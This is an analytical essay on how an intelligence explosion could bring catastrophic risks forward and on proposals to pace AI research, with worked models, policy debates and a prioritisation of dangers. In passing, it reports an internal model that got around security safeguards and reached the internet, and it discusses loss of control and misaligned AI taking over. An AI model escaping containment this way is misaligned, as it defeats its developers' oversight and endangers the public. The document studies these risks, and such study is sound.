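window = (D − T)/s + f × (1 − 1/s)

The first term shrinks with speed and the second grows. The table applies the formula to the same example with different values of f.

| Years of the defence that cannot be compressed | Window at today's pace | Window at 2× speed | Window at 10× speed |
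|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 1 year | 0.2 years |
| 1 | 2 years | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |
| 2 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 5 | 2 years | 3.5 years | 4.7 years |
| 10 | 2 years | 6 years | 9.2 years |

Faster progress lengthens the window whenever the part of the defence that cannot be sped up takes longer than the original window. Premise 3, that defences speed up less than dangers, is therefore easier to satisfy than it sounds. Even if nearly all of the defence accelerates, a single slow step can be enough to make the danger grow.

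The danger may have slow steps too. If g years of the work behind it cannot be compressed, f − g replaces f in the formula. In the example, a danger with three incompressible years would leave the window at two years, and one with more than three would shorten it. Almost all the work behind a cyberattack can be compressed, but much of the work behind mirror life may not be. Growing a virus for an engineered pandemic takes weeks or months, while equipping a country to stop the pandemic takes years.

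If the yearly risk stays the same, a longer window means a larger danger. At 1% a year, the total risk is 2% over two years and 4.6% over 4.7 years. The yearly risk could change if, for example, attackers kept getting better AI while defenders waited for factories.

### What stays slow

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the phrase "asymmetric acceleration" for technology speeding up while people and institutions do not. In their thought experiment, people are awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. Machines could still invent a vaccine for them, but they would have trouble reading the evidence, agreeing on who should pay and persuading their neighbours to take it.

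Institutions also add delays, such as annual budgets, election cycles and court cases. Factories need land, equipment and trained staff. A vaccine trial has to last until enough participants have been exposed to the disease, and better analysis can't make a side effect that takes six months appear any sooner. Some delays are choices, such as notice periods, which a government can waive in an emergency.

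AI might also shorten some of the human delays. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI helped people with different views find common ground. More speculatively, they mention brain-computer interfaces that would let people think and coordinate faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent advisers to help significantly, but the people receiving the advice would still think at the same speed. Societies have also learned much of what they know about governing technology through trial and error over lifetimes, which would be far too slow.

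Attackers have human limits too, so a terrorist group would be awake for the same hour and forty minutes. But an attack needs only a few people to agree and act, while most defences against a pandemic need millions. Uncontrolled AI systems could act without waiting for people to wake up.

Defenders can start slow work before the fast work is finished. If the five years in the example that can't be shortened could begin today and run alongside the research, the defence would arrive in year five, and the window would shrink from 4.7 years to three. The two often can't fully overlap, since nobody can build a factory for a product that doesn't exist yet, but laws and buildings can usually come first.

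Slow defences also make windows overlap. For example, three unrelated dangers might each have a two-year window at today's pace and a defence that includes five years of work that cannot be sped up.

| | Window at today's pace | Window at 10× speed |
|---|---|---|
| Danger A | years 5 to 7 | years 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Danger B | years 10 to 12 | years 1 to 5.7 |
| Danger C | years 20 to 22 | years 2 to 6.7 |

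At today's pace, people deal with one danger at a time and have years in between. At ten times the pace, all three windows are open from year 2 until after year 5. With a 1% yearly risk in each window, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises from about 6% to about 13%. These figures exclude the strain on governments that have to handle all three dangers with the same officials and money. This is the strongest argument for premise 4, that risks arrive together and leave less time to prepare. Late defences are enough to make the risks overlap, even if the dangers first appear at different times.

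### The lag of open models

Many attackers will get a dangerous capability only when it reaches open models, which Epoch AI estimates lag the best closed ones by about four months. If software quality doubles every 4.5 months, as in the worked example for the research loop, the software behind the best closed models is just under twice as good as that behind open models. If progress went ten times faster and the lag stayed at four months, it would be almost 500 times as good.

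Defenders with the closed models would therefore have the same four months to prepare, with far better tools. But in the example above, where the defence includes five slow years, the danger would reach most attackers in year 2.3 instead of year 2, and the window would still last about 4.4 years.

The lag would shrink instead if open developers automated their research just as well. Epoch's estimate describes a period without an intelligence explosion, so it can't show which is more likely. A short lag would give defenders less warning, but a wide gap in capability would give whoever holds the leading model more power over everyone else.

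### The urn of inventions

Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nobody has drawn one yet, but people keep inventing things and can't uninvent them. One of his examples is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear explosive from common materials.

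If each of the next 100 major inventions has a 0.1% chance of being a black ball, the chance that at least one is a black ball is 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%, whether people make the inventions over a century or a decade. On this model, an intelligence explosion brings the catastrophe forward without making it more likely, unless it also leads people to make inventions they would otherwise never have made.

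That conclusion assumes that a ball's colour is fixed, but Bostrom makes it depend on the state of the world. A black ball is fatal while governments have little ability to stop individuals from using it and no reliable way to stop one another. If people had time to change this between draws, some black balls would turn grey. If drawing faster doubled the danger of each ball, the total in the example would rise to about 18%. The order of the draws also matters, since a cheap way to clean indoor air makes a later discovery about viruses less dangerous.

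### When faster growth lowers total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner put both kinds of risk into one model. In simplified form, the hazard per year is proportional to v^ζ, where v is the speed of technological progress and ζ measures how much speed adds to danger. The time people spend at each level of technology is proportional to 1/v, so the total hazard on the way from one level to another is proportional to

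v^(ζ − 1)

A pure state risk has ζ = 0, and the urn has ζ = 1. The table starts from a total risk of 4.9% at the ordinary pace.

| ζ | Total risk at the ordinary pace | Total risk at 10× speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure state risk) | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 4.9% | 1.6% |
| 1 (the urn) | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 1.5 | 4.9% | 15% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 39% |

Nobody has measured ζ for AI or biotechnology. It could be below 1 if one precaution covers many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of wastewater monitoring, which protects against every biological experiment under way, however many there are. Safety equipment is different, because each laboratory needs its own. In AI companies, where a few supervisors have to watch more and more automated researchers, ζ could easily be above 1.

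Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for speed is strongest for state risks. If technology will eventually make the world very safe, faster progress shortens the dangerous period. If it never will, catastrophe is certain eventually at any speed. Stopping progress wouldn't solve the problem either. They imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The world would be safer at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the shock were repeated enough times, one of those standoffs would end in catastrophe.

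They also explain why the world might become safer as people get richer. An extra dollar of consumption becomes worth less to people and their lives become worth more, so they give up more consumption for safety. Risk could therefore rise and then fall as technology advances, much as pollution has in some countries. In a numerical example, the yearly hazard today is 0.1% and the long-run chance of survival is 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in progress would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, but one extra percentage point of transition risk from hurried AI development would cancel the gain.

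The conclusion covers only a perfectly balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects risk speeds up equally. The paper's counterexample has a hazard of A × x, where A is technology and x = (1 + t)^(−2) represents policies and tools that make the world safer on a fixed schedule. If A grows like (1 + t)^0.5, the hazard falls fast enough that the total hazard over time stays finite, and civilisation may survive. If A speeds up to (1 + t)^1.5 and x doesn't change, the yearly hazard still falls, but so slowly that the total grows without limit and catastrophe becomes certain. An intelligence explosion that left institutions behind would resemble the counterexample more than the main model.

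The model with policy also has a single planner who weighs consumption against safety sensibly. States and companies racing each other don't, because each gets the benefit of its own speed but shares the danger with everyone. Wealth also has to come in time, and a software-driven intelligence explosion could produce dangerous capabilities years before most people were any richer, when they would still be unwilling to pay much for safety.

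*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) differs from the model with a cautious planner mainly in assuming that no one responds to the danger. In a world run by transformative AI that does nothing to reduce existential risk, faster growth raises the hazard rate. In one version, the hazard rate is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so it rises by a constant amount each year when consumption grows exponentially.

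In a revision of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". They add that if danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experimentation, faster growth increases transition risk, and the safest pace may be finite. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes that passage but goes much further than the paper, concluding, "Risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." The paper is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but it offers much less guidance on whether the next ten years of AI progress should take ten years or one.

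Delaying a catastrophe is also different from lowering the chance that it ever happens. If catastrophe is certain in the long run, acceleration leaves that chance at 100% but can greatly shorten the time civilisation has left, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge. Most people would care about losing that time. The model also concerns extinction or something equally final, whereas a pandemic that kills several million people can happen more than once.

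### If defenders speed up too

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that many accounts of AI catastrophe speed up attack but not defence. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he criticises a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which an AI system kills nearly everyone in 2030 with biological weapons that spread quietly. People in the scenario can cure cancer and ageing by then, and Buterin asks why they would have no better protection against viruses than they had in 2025.

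He estimates that better indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate tests threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system 1.5-fold. Together, these would cut it 18-fold. One case of a disease as contagious as measles, which can infect about 15 other people, would then infect fewer than one on average, and the disease would die out. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install filters and sensors in buildings.

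The multiplication depends on near-complete coverage. If only half of all transmission happened in places with the better air, the fourfold reduction would become 1.6-fold and the total about sevenfold, and each case of the measles-like disease would still infect two people. Buterin doesn't claim his defences would be complete, but he thinks a high chance that an attack would partly fail could be enough to deter an AI system that already holds a powerful position. That seems right for a system with something to lose, but the chance of partial failure wouldn't deter a terrorist who wants only to do damage.

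Buterin argues that such defences work only if no single AI controls security everywhere, can hack every other defender at once, or dominates information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves. All three conditions fail if one developer gets far enough ahead. He therefore worries about a wide gap between the leading AI and the rest, and would rather make everyone harder to hurt than have a global authority hunt for threats.

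His argument works best against scenarios in which the attacker also needs advanced industry, because robots that can build a million factories can also install many air filters. It is weaker for the years before such robots exist, when AI can already design a pathogen but people still have to fit the filters by hand. Buterin himself says that his case becomes more convincing the longer superhuman AI takes to arrive, and he would prefer ten years to three, and thirty to ten.

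## Slowing AI research as one response to several dangers

If faster AI research brings several dangers forward, slowing it should give people more time to prepare for all of them. An extra year before AI reaches a given level of ability helps vaccine makers, software engineers and alignment researchers, whereas an air filter does nothing about a misaligned AI system. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* makes this case, suggesting that people could use the time to improve alignment and security around biological laboratories. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2026 that developers may have to slow down so that society can "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

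Supporters usually call this "pacing". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when developers in one country, or worldwide, build AI systems above a specified capability level. Daniel Eth, one of Chan's co-authors, compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that nobody can turn off, in a quote included in the blogger thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Others want to go further, and more than 50,000 people signed a Future of Life Institute open letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, according to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

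### What would be slowed, and how

Governments can't control the pace of AI research without information about it. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring companies to give governments and outside auditors much the same figures that Cunningham and colleagues listed, along with reports on how they oversee their AI researchers and on any incidents. Current laws either don't adequately cover AI that a company uses only internally or don't specify which figures to report. Outside evaluators could also test a system before the company uses it for research, or work on site at the company, as US nuclear and bank supervisors already do.

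Governments could then set conditions for expanding automated research. A company might have to show that it can monitor its AI researchers before adding more, or keep the capabilities of its AI systems from rising by more than a set amount in a given period. Inspectors would watch the data centres that run this research, and governments would agree with the operators in advance on how to pause particular workloads. An international agreement would also need ways to check that each side was complying.

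A limit on growth need not slow today's progress. In the worked example for the research loop, the ninth doubling of software quality comes after about 17 months. A rule allowing at most one doubling every 4.5 months would not delay the first doubling, but it would push the ninth back to about 40 months.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives some theoretical support for such rules. In its economic model, people learn about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting, and an adaptive cap on the technology's growth rate gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the details of how people learn. But a regulator can only cap what it can measure. OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity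 differently. It would also miss much of what later training and better tools add to a model.

A waiting period is easier to enforce. Dario Amodei wants a law that would stop companies from using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. This would set a legal minimum for what Ord calls the generation time, the time needed to complete one cycle of the loop. The table shows the largest effect such a wait could have, because it assumes that work on the next model stops completely in the meantime. In practice, the company could continue that work with its older models.

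| Time per generation without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 104 days (1.2× as long) | 180 days (2×) |
| 30 days | 44 days (1.5×) | 120 days (4×) |
| 14 days | 28 days (2×) | 104 days (7.4×) |

A fixed wait between model generations therefore slows progress most when self-improvement is fastest, which is when people most need the time. If no intelligence explosion is coming, it slows progress much less. Its main weakness is that it doesn't limit how much each generation can improve on the last. Companies might respond by making bigger jumps between models, and regulators would have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

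### What companies and governments have done

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatories. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories want the option in case it becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

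Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that companies must slow down now, both because AI's role in its own development had drastically sped up progress since about the summer and because of the Hugging Face attack. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, since models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He believes today's models are worth studying and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed evaluators inside every leading company, common limits among companies in democracies, and attempts to reach agreement with authoritarian governments.

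OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models that month, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company said the pause had hurt its competitive position.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. The company also adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period. UA.News reports that it has moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, though smaller-scale research continues. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks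 about twice as fast as a year before. METR estimated that help from AI was a large part of the reason.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much any of this slowed research. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining starts. Its author still believes the company changed its schedule, because Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in an October filing to investors, and false statements in such a filing carry legal risk. Embedded evaluators could check the dates, but thezvi says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets.

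Governments have done less to slow AI. In September 2026, the United States moved to set up a hotline with China to report AI incidents, and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei welcomes both in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and says the accord advocates measures similar to embedding evaluators. But the accord is voluntary, and a hotline helps governments respond to incidents without limiting how fast anyone develops AI.

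The most ambitious proposal is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes the plan's core as a treaty on computing power that would replace voluntary promises by companies. The group also thinks the US government could already make American companies slow down "with essentially no further preparation". The government may be able to give that order now, but checking that companies obeyed would take more preparation.

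### How much time a slowdown could buy

A company that slows down alone can delay progress only by about as long as its lead over its rivals. WPXI reports Amodei as saying that the leading US companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a company with a three-month lead stopped for a year, a rival would catch up after about three months and go on to build more capable models. If every US company stopped, the delay could last about six to 12 months, or longer if followers depend on copying the leaders. thezvi thinks the US lead is larger than Amodei suggests, particularly because he doubts that China would push the frontier much further on its own.

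A joint slowdown would allow more time, but competitors who agree to one might break antitrust law. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal, according to UA.News. A law requiring every company to slow down would remove this problem and keep cautious companies from losing business to reckless ones.

An agreement with China would be harder. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while seeking its cooperation. The restrictions lengthen the US lead, so American companies could safely slow down for longer, but they also make the offer look self-serving. China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb the country's AI development, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. An expert in CNA's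 *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties. Both governments do have a selfish reason to try, since neither would benefit from an AI system that escaped human control.

Amodei calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely. The worry about authoritarian states would disappear if every country paused, and thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support such a pause. Thezvi also complains that Amodei never explains why he thinks safe development is possible.

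The time needed to prepare varies by danger. Six weeks is long enough to repair a lot of software, and an extra year or two might transform alignment research. A country that needs five years to clean the air in its public buildings would gain little from a six-week delay. For such a project, a modest slowdown helps only if it begins long before the danger is close. A ten-year delay like the one in *AI 2040* would allow time for nearly all the slow defences, but it is the least likely to happen.

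In Gan's model, extra time reduces total risk only if safety research improves enough to outweigh the longer exposure to AI systems already in use. Moving engineers into safety work, as Anthropic has done, is therefore as important as delaying the next model.

### Dangers that would advance anyway

Slowing the research loop might not prevent a technology explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up science greatly even without a software feedback loop. To slow technology as a whole, a government would also have to limit the growth of computing power or the use of AI in other fields, which would require far greater sacrifices. Limiting the loop might still delay the explosion or make it less abrupt.

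Slowing AI research would help most with loss of control, because the research itself creates that danger. It would delay the next jump in cyberattack ability, but attackers could keep using the open models they already have. Virologists would also continue their work, and existing AI models can answer many of their questions.

Slowing AI research would help least against mirror life. In the earlier example, AI that sped up only the thinking brought mirror life forward from year 20 to year 14, so slowing AI could delay it by at most six years. Chemists would continue to learn how to make mirror molecules, so governments would need to ban building mirror organisms whatever they did about AI.

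### What a delay would cost

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year worldwide. If a one-year slowdown delayed treatments that would have prevented 5% of those deaths, about three million more people would die.

Whether that is worth it depends heavily on how bad the catastrophe would be. If the slowdown reduced the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save about 80 million people now alive, on average. If it reduced the chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people by the same amount, it would save only 100,000. To make up for three million deaths, it would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about 0.04 percentage points, or the chance of that pandemic by 30 points. Judging from these numbers,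 which are invented, the case for a long slowdown seems to rest mostly on loss of control and the very worst biological disasters, and cyberattacks alone probably couldn't justify one.

Slowing AI research may do less harm than in the example. Doctors and scientists could keep using existing models, and clinical trials would still take up much of the time needed to develop cures. A one-year delay in AI research might then delay medicine by only a few months.

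Some rules can also exempt defensive work. Anthropic's 14-day wait covers only research that aims to make future models more capable, so its staff can use a new model for alignment and security from the start. A vaccine developer could use the model too, since the rule doesn't restrict medical research. Companies could also give vetted defenders a head start by granting them access during the wait. A rule that blocks training can't allow any of these uses, because there would be no new model to use.

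Exempting safety research from a slowdown creates a problem, because the same research can also advance AI capabilities. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better automated researcher. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety. Evaluators embedded in AI companies would be better placed to decide, if the companies gave them enough access.

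Elon Musk has suggested that research is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would keep the newest tools from attackers, but also from most defenders. The research loop would continue inside the companies, where a few people would have systems far better than anyone else's. Withholding capabilities would therefore do little to prevent loss of control and could make it easier to seize power.

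### Who would control the pace

Governments can also abuse a power to restrain AI. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could allow a government to slow every company except a favoured one. If an intelligence explosion followed, that company and its allies in government might gain a decisive advantage. Published thresholds, independent courts and equal treatment for the government's own AI projects would reduce this risk, though a government that wanted to seize power might ignore these safeguards.

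Companies could abuse the rules too. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to shape regulation in its own favour. The journalist Reed Albergotti notes that a slowdown would also save AI companies money, since each new model costs more than the last. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this is a typical case of an industry capturing its regulator, because capture usually happens slowly and in private, while the argument about AI is very public. UA.News, which reports all three views, adds that Amodei leaves regulators to decide which companies the rules would cover. Their choice could determine whether the rules restrain the leading companies or burden smaller competitors.

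Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but argues that the industry shouldn't regulate itself, least of all under the leading company's guidance. This is a good reason to prefer laws to voluntary pledges, and Amodei now asks for laws. thezvi worries that even laws might be ineffective, because a company could meet every formal requirement for a risk report and still hide the real problems.

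### The case against a slowdown

President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto recounts. According to CBS News, he said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". If China took the lead, the United States could lose a military advantage and much of its influence over how others use AI. That risk is a strong objection to a long slowdown by the United States alone, but a weaker one to a delay that uses only part of its lead, or to an agreement that binds both countries.

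Some technology executives also see no need for an industry-wide slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg implied as much in September, ETV Bharat reported, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Letting each company judge its own models avoids a general delay and gives governments no new powers. It works for problems that a company can detect and wants to fix, but it doesn't protect the public from the least careful company. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also disagrees with the calls to slow down. His company sells the chips that AI developers need, so he has a financial interest in a faster pace, much as some AI companies may have in a slower one.

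Other critics think the catastrophes are too far-fetched to justify a slowdown. The security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade says the arguments for them "don't really hold water". The Los Angeles Times also cites a RAND study which found that AI could not currently cause nuclear weapons to be used, because the systems that control them have strict safeguards. According to the study, this could change if militaries gave AI a part in launch decisions.

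The nuclear example suggests an alternative to slowing AI, which is to control something that each danger requires. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can refuse suspicious orders, and governments can monitor purchases of mirror molecules. If every danger could be blocked this way, a general slowdown would be unnecessary. Loss of control inside an AI company is the hardest case for this approach, because the only things to control there are the research itself and the computers that run it.

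## How to divide effort among the dangers

An intelligence explosion could make every catastrophic risk larger and still leave their ranking unchanged. The value of a little more work on a danger is roughly the size of the risk times the share of it that the work removes. Suppose another $10 million would remove 2% of a cyber risk with 100,000 expected deaths, or 1% of a pandemic risk with 500,000. The money would save 2,000 lives if spent on cyber defence or 5,000 if spent on pandemic defence. If both risks tripled and the percentages stayed the same, it would save 6,000 or 15,000, so pandemic defence would still save two and a half times as many lives. The increase would be a reason to move money from other causes to both dangers, and to do it sooner, but not to shift money between the two.

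If each doubling of spending on a danger removes as much risk as the previous doubling, the best way to divide the whole budget is in proportion to the size of each risk multiplied by how easily money reduces it. Tripling every risk doesn't change those proportions.

The argument isn't exact, because a probability can't exceed 100%. If people faced the same hazard three times, a 2% chance of catastrophe would become 5.9%, almost three times as large, but a 40% chance would become 78%, less than twice as large. Someone who thinks AI takeover is likely should therefore expect a uniform speed-up to raise the smaller risks by a larger factor than the risk of takeover.

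Unequal acceleration could change priorities much more than equal acceleration could. One danger might arrive before the defence against it is ready, while another might not. Some work could also become pointless because AI will soon do it better, and other work could become urgent because it will take years even with AI's help.

### Alignment first

Some people who expect superintelligence would put nearly all effort into alignment, a view that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains and rejects. They argue that everything else can wait, because a misaligned superintelligence would take over and make the other dangers irrelevant, while people could use an aligned one to deal with them.

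MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. If AI will soon be far better at discovering drugs, a chemist who searches for them by hand today makes a difference only until that AI arrives. They also see limited value in preparing for nanotechnology now, because it will probably come late in the technology explosion.

But the alignment-first plan works only if aligned superintelligence arrives well before the other dangers do, because some defences, such as air cleaning, would still take years to put in place.

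Seizure of power is a clearer counterexample. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that people will be able to seize power with AI before AI can seize it alone, because a leader willing to try would already have a lot of power. If a small group controlled the superintelligence, nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

Even an aligned superintelligence might have to restrict people's freedom to protect them from biological weapons. The blog post *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that it could eliminate the danger only by controlling what human scientists can do. That goes too far, since clean air and good masks protect people without controlling anyone, though they may not reduce the risk to zero. The post is more convincing when it points out that making an AI system aligned doesn't settle how much surveillance people should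 accept in return for safety. Someone has to decide that before handing the problem to an AI system.

Alignment may well deserve the largest share of effort if takeover is much more likely than the other catastrophes. But that wouldn't justify putting no effort into dangers that could arrive first.

### How takeoff speed affects the ranking

"Takeoff" here means the period between AI that greatly speeds up science and superintelligence that can prevent disasters. According to the same post, biological risk rises throughout this period, even if every AI system refuses to help make weapons. Its example is a scientist who wants to build a pathogen that kills everyone. Nobody knows enough to do that in 2026, but if AI delivers a century of progress in ten years, ordinary scientific knowledge might be enough by 2036.

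A longer takeoff gives researchers more time to solve alignment, but it also exposes people to the risk of a biological catastrophe for longer.

Invented numbers show how the length of an AI takeoff could affect both the total risk and the ranking of dangers. Suppose the chance of AI takeover is 30% in a one-year takeoff and 10% in a ten-year one, while the chance of an equally severe biological catastrophe is 1% a year. In the one-year takeoff, the biological risk is only 1%, and the combined risk is about 31%. In the ten-year takeoff, the biological risk grows to 9.6%, but the combined risk falls to about 19%. The ten-year takeoff would be more dangerous overall only if the biological risk exceeded about 2.8% a year. Someone can therefore consistently want AI to develop more slowly and want more money for biological defence, since slower development leaves more time for a biological catastrophe.

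Readers of the post objected that it assumes faster progress in biology but not in the means of managing biology. One cited Claude Mythos Preview, arguing that even a short head start lets defenders fix every flaw such a model can find. That may be true of much software, but installing air filters takes longer than a few months. Another reader suggested steering AI towards defence, for example by training it to monitor purchases of dangerous materials. If this halved the yearly risk in the example, the ten-year risk would fall from 9.6% to 4.9%.

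The balance between attack and defence matters to a funder, because defences affect how likely extinction is, and the size of that chance matters a great deal. According to the post, the balance is irrelevant because new knowledge would raise the chance of extinction from about zero to something above zero either way, but that leaves open how far above zero it would be.

### Biology early

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, put the existential risk from AI at about 20–30% and from biology at about 1–3%. She still suggested that many generalists (people with skills such as operations and research) should move from AI safety to biosecurity. She thought biosecurity was much more neglected and that there was plenty of straightforward work to do in detecting pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and developing sterilisation technology.

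At the midpoints of her ranges, the AI risk is about 12 times as large as the biological risk. An extra person would therefore do more good in biology only if the share of the biological risk they could remove was more than 12 times the share of the AI risk they could remove. This is possible if far fewer people work on biology, because the first few to join a field usually take on its most valuable projects. For the same reason, her advice could stop being right once enough people had followed it.

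Her comparison may also understate the value of biological defence. She thinks the 1–3% figure for biological risk includes people who misuse AI but leaves out misaligned AI that uses a pathogen to take over, which masks and clean air would also help against. She relied largely on her colleague Andrew Snyder-Beattie for this figure. One commenter saw little evidence of any existential risk from biology, and another replied that mirror life was a concrete example.

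*Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* also argues for acting now, because the world is in, or quickly approaching, a transitional period in which biodefense work has unusually high leverage. That is consistent with the danger growing before AI can provide adequate protection. Irreversibility makes the case for early action strongest for mirror life, since people could contain or outlast many pandemics but might never remove mirror bacteria from the wild.

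### Work that can't wait for better AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse would prepare for more than alignment and biology, but not for everything. To choose what to work on now, they ask whether a challenge will arise, or an opportunity to deal with it will close, before superintelligence can help. They also ask whether work today could change who gets that help, how good it is, or how soon it comes.

Opportunities can close early for several reasons. New rules set precedents, and the last major treaty on outer space has barely changed in nearly 60 years. Negotiating a treaty or training officials takes years. Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, but once one of them had won, it would have no reason to share.

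Access to AI help depends partly on administrative work. British and American civil servants in sensitive areas can't easily use the best models available to the public. A government that changes its purchasing rules now might get useful advice months earlier, which could be a long time during an intelligence explosion.

The table applies these tests to the dangers in question.

| Danger | Could it arrive before AI can deal with it? | Opportunity that may close early | Work that shouldn't wait |
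|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes, for organisations that update slowly | Years in which to replace old industrial equipment | Replacing or disconnecting that equipment |
| Engineered pandemics | Yes | Years in which to equip buildings and workers | Air cleaning, stockpiles and early detection |
| Mirror life | Probably not, unless laboratory work speeds up greatly | Agreement while nobody is close to building it | A ban and monitoring of key purchases |
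| Loss of control | Yes, if alignment isn't solved in time | Learning from systems that people can still correct | Alignment research and better monitoring |
| Seizure of power | Yes | Agreement on limits before anyone knows who would gain from breaking them | Rules on who controls powerful AI |

Every danger on the list has some work that shouldn't wait, so we can't use the tests to rank the dangers. They are more useful for choosing among projects within each one. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that much of this preparation costs little if no intelligence explosion comes. That's true of a treaty on mirror life, but cleaning the air in a whole country's public buildings is expensive, and the case for it has to rest partly on preventing ordinary infections.

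### A worked example

Size, timing and tractability can be put into one calculation:

score = size × chance of arriving before adequate help × share of the risk removed per unit of effort

Size is the expected harm if the danger arrives before adequate help, with loss of control set at 100. All the numbers are invented.

| Danger | Size | Chance, one-year takeoff | Share removed, one-year takeoff | Score, one-year takeoff | Chance, ten-year takeoff | Share removed, ten-year takeoff | Score, ten-year takeoff |
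|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 100 | 60% | 1% | 0.60 | 20% | 2% | 0.40 |
| Engineered pandemics | 20 | 20% | 2% | 0.08 | 70% | 5% | 0.70 |
| Mirror life | 30 | 2% | 10% | 0.06 | 20% | 10% | 0.60 |
| Cyberattacks | 2 | 80% | 2% | 0.03 | 90% | 3% | 0.05 |

Loss of control ranks first by a wide margin in the one-year takeoff but third in the ten-year one, behind pandemics and mirror life. A longer takeoff gives attackers more time to build a pathogen, and it also gives defenders time to finish slow projects, so each unit of effort removes more of the biological risk. Mirror life is unlikely to arrive early, but it scores well because an agreement not to build it might be effective and take little effort. Cyberattacks stay last because their direct harm is small, although preventing them could be worth more than this score because attackers could steal model weights.

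A funder who doesn't know how long the takeoff will last can weight the scores by probability. Loss of control then scores higher than pandemics if the one-year takeoff has more than about a 37% chance. This result is fragile because nobody knows to within a factor of two what share of each risk a unit of effort would remove. If it removed 2.5% of the pandemic risk in the ten-year takeoff instead of 5%, pandemics would score 0.35 and fall below loss of control in both cases.

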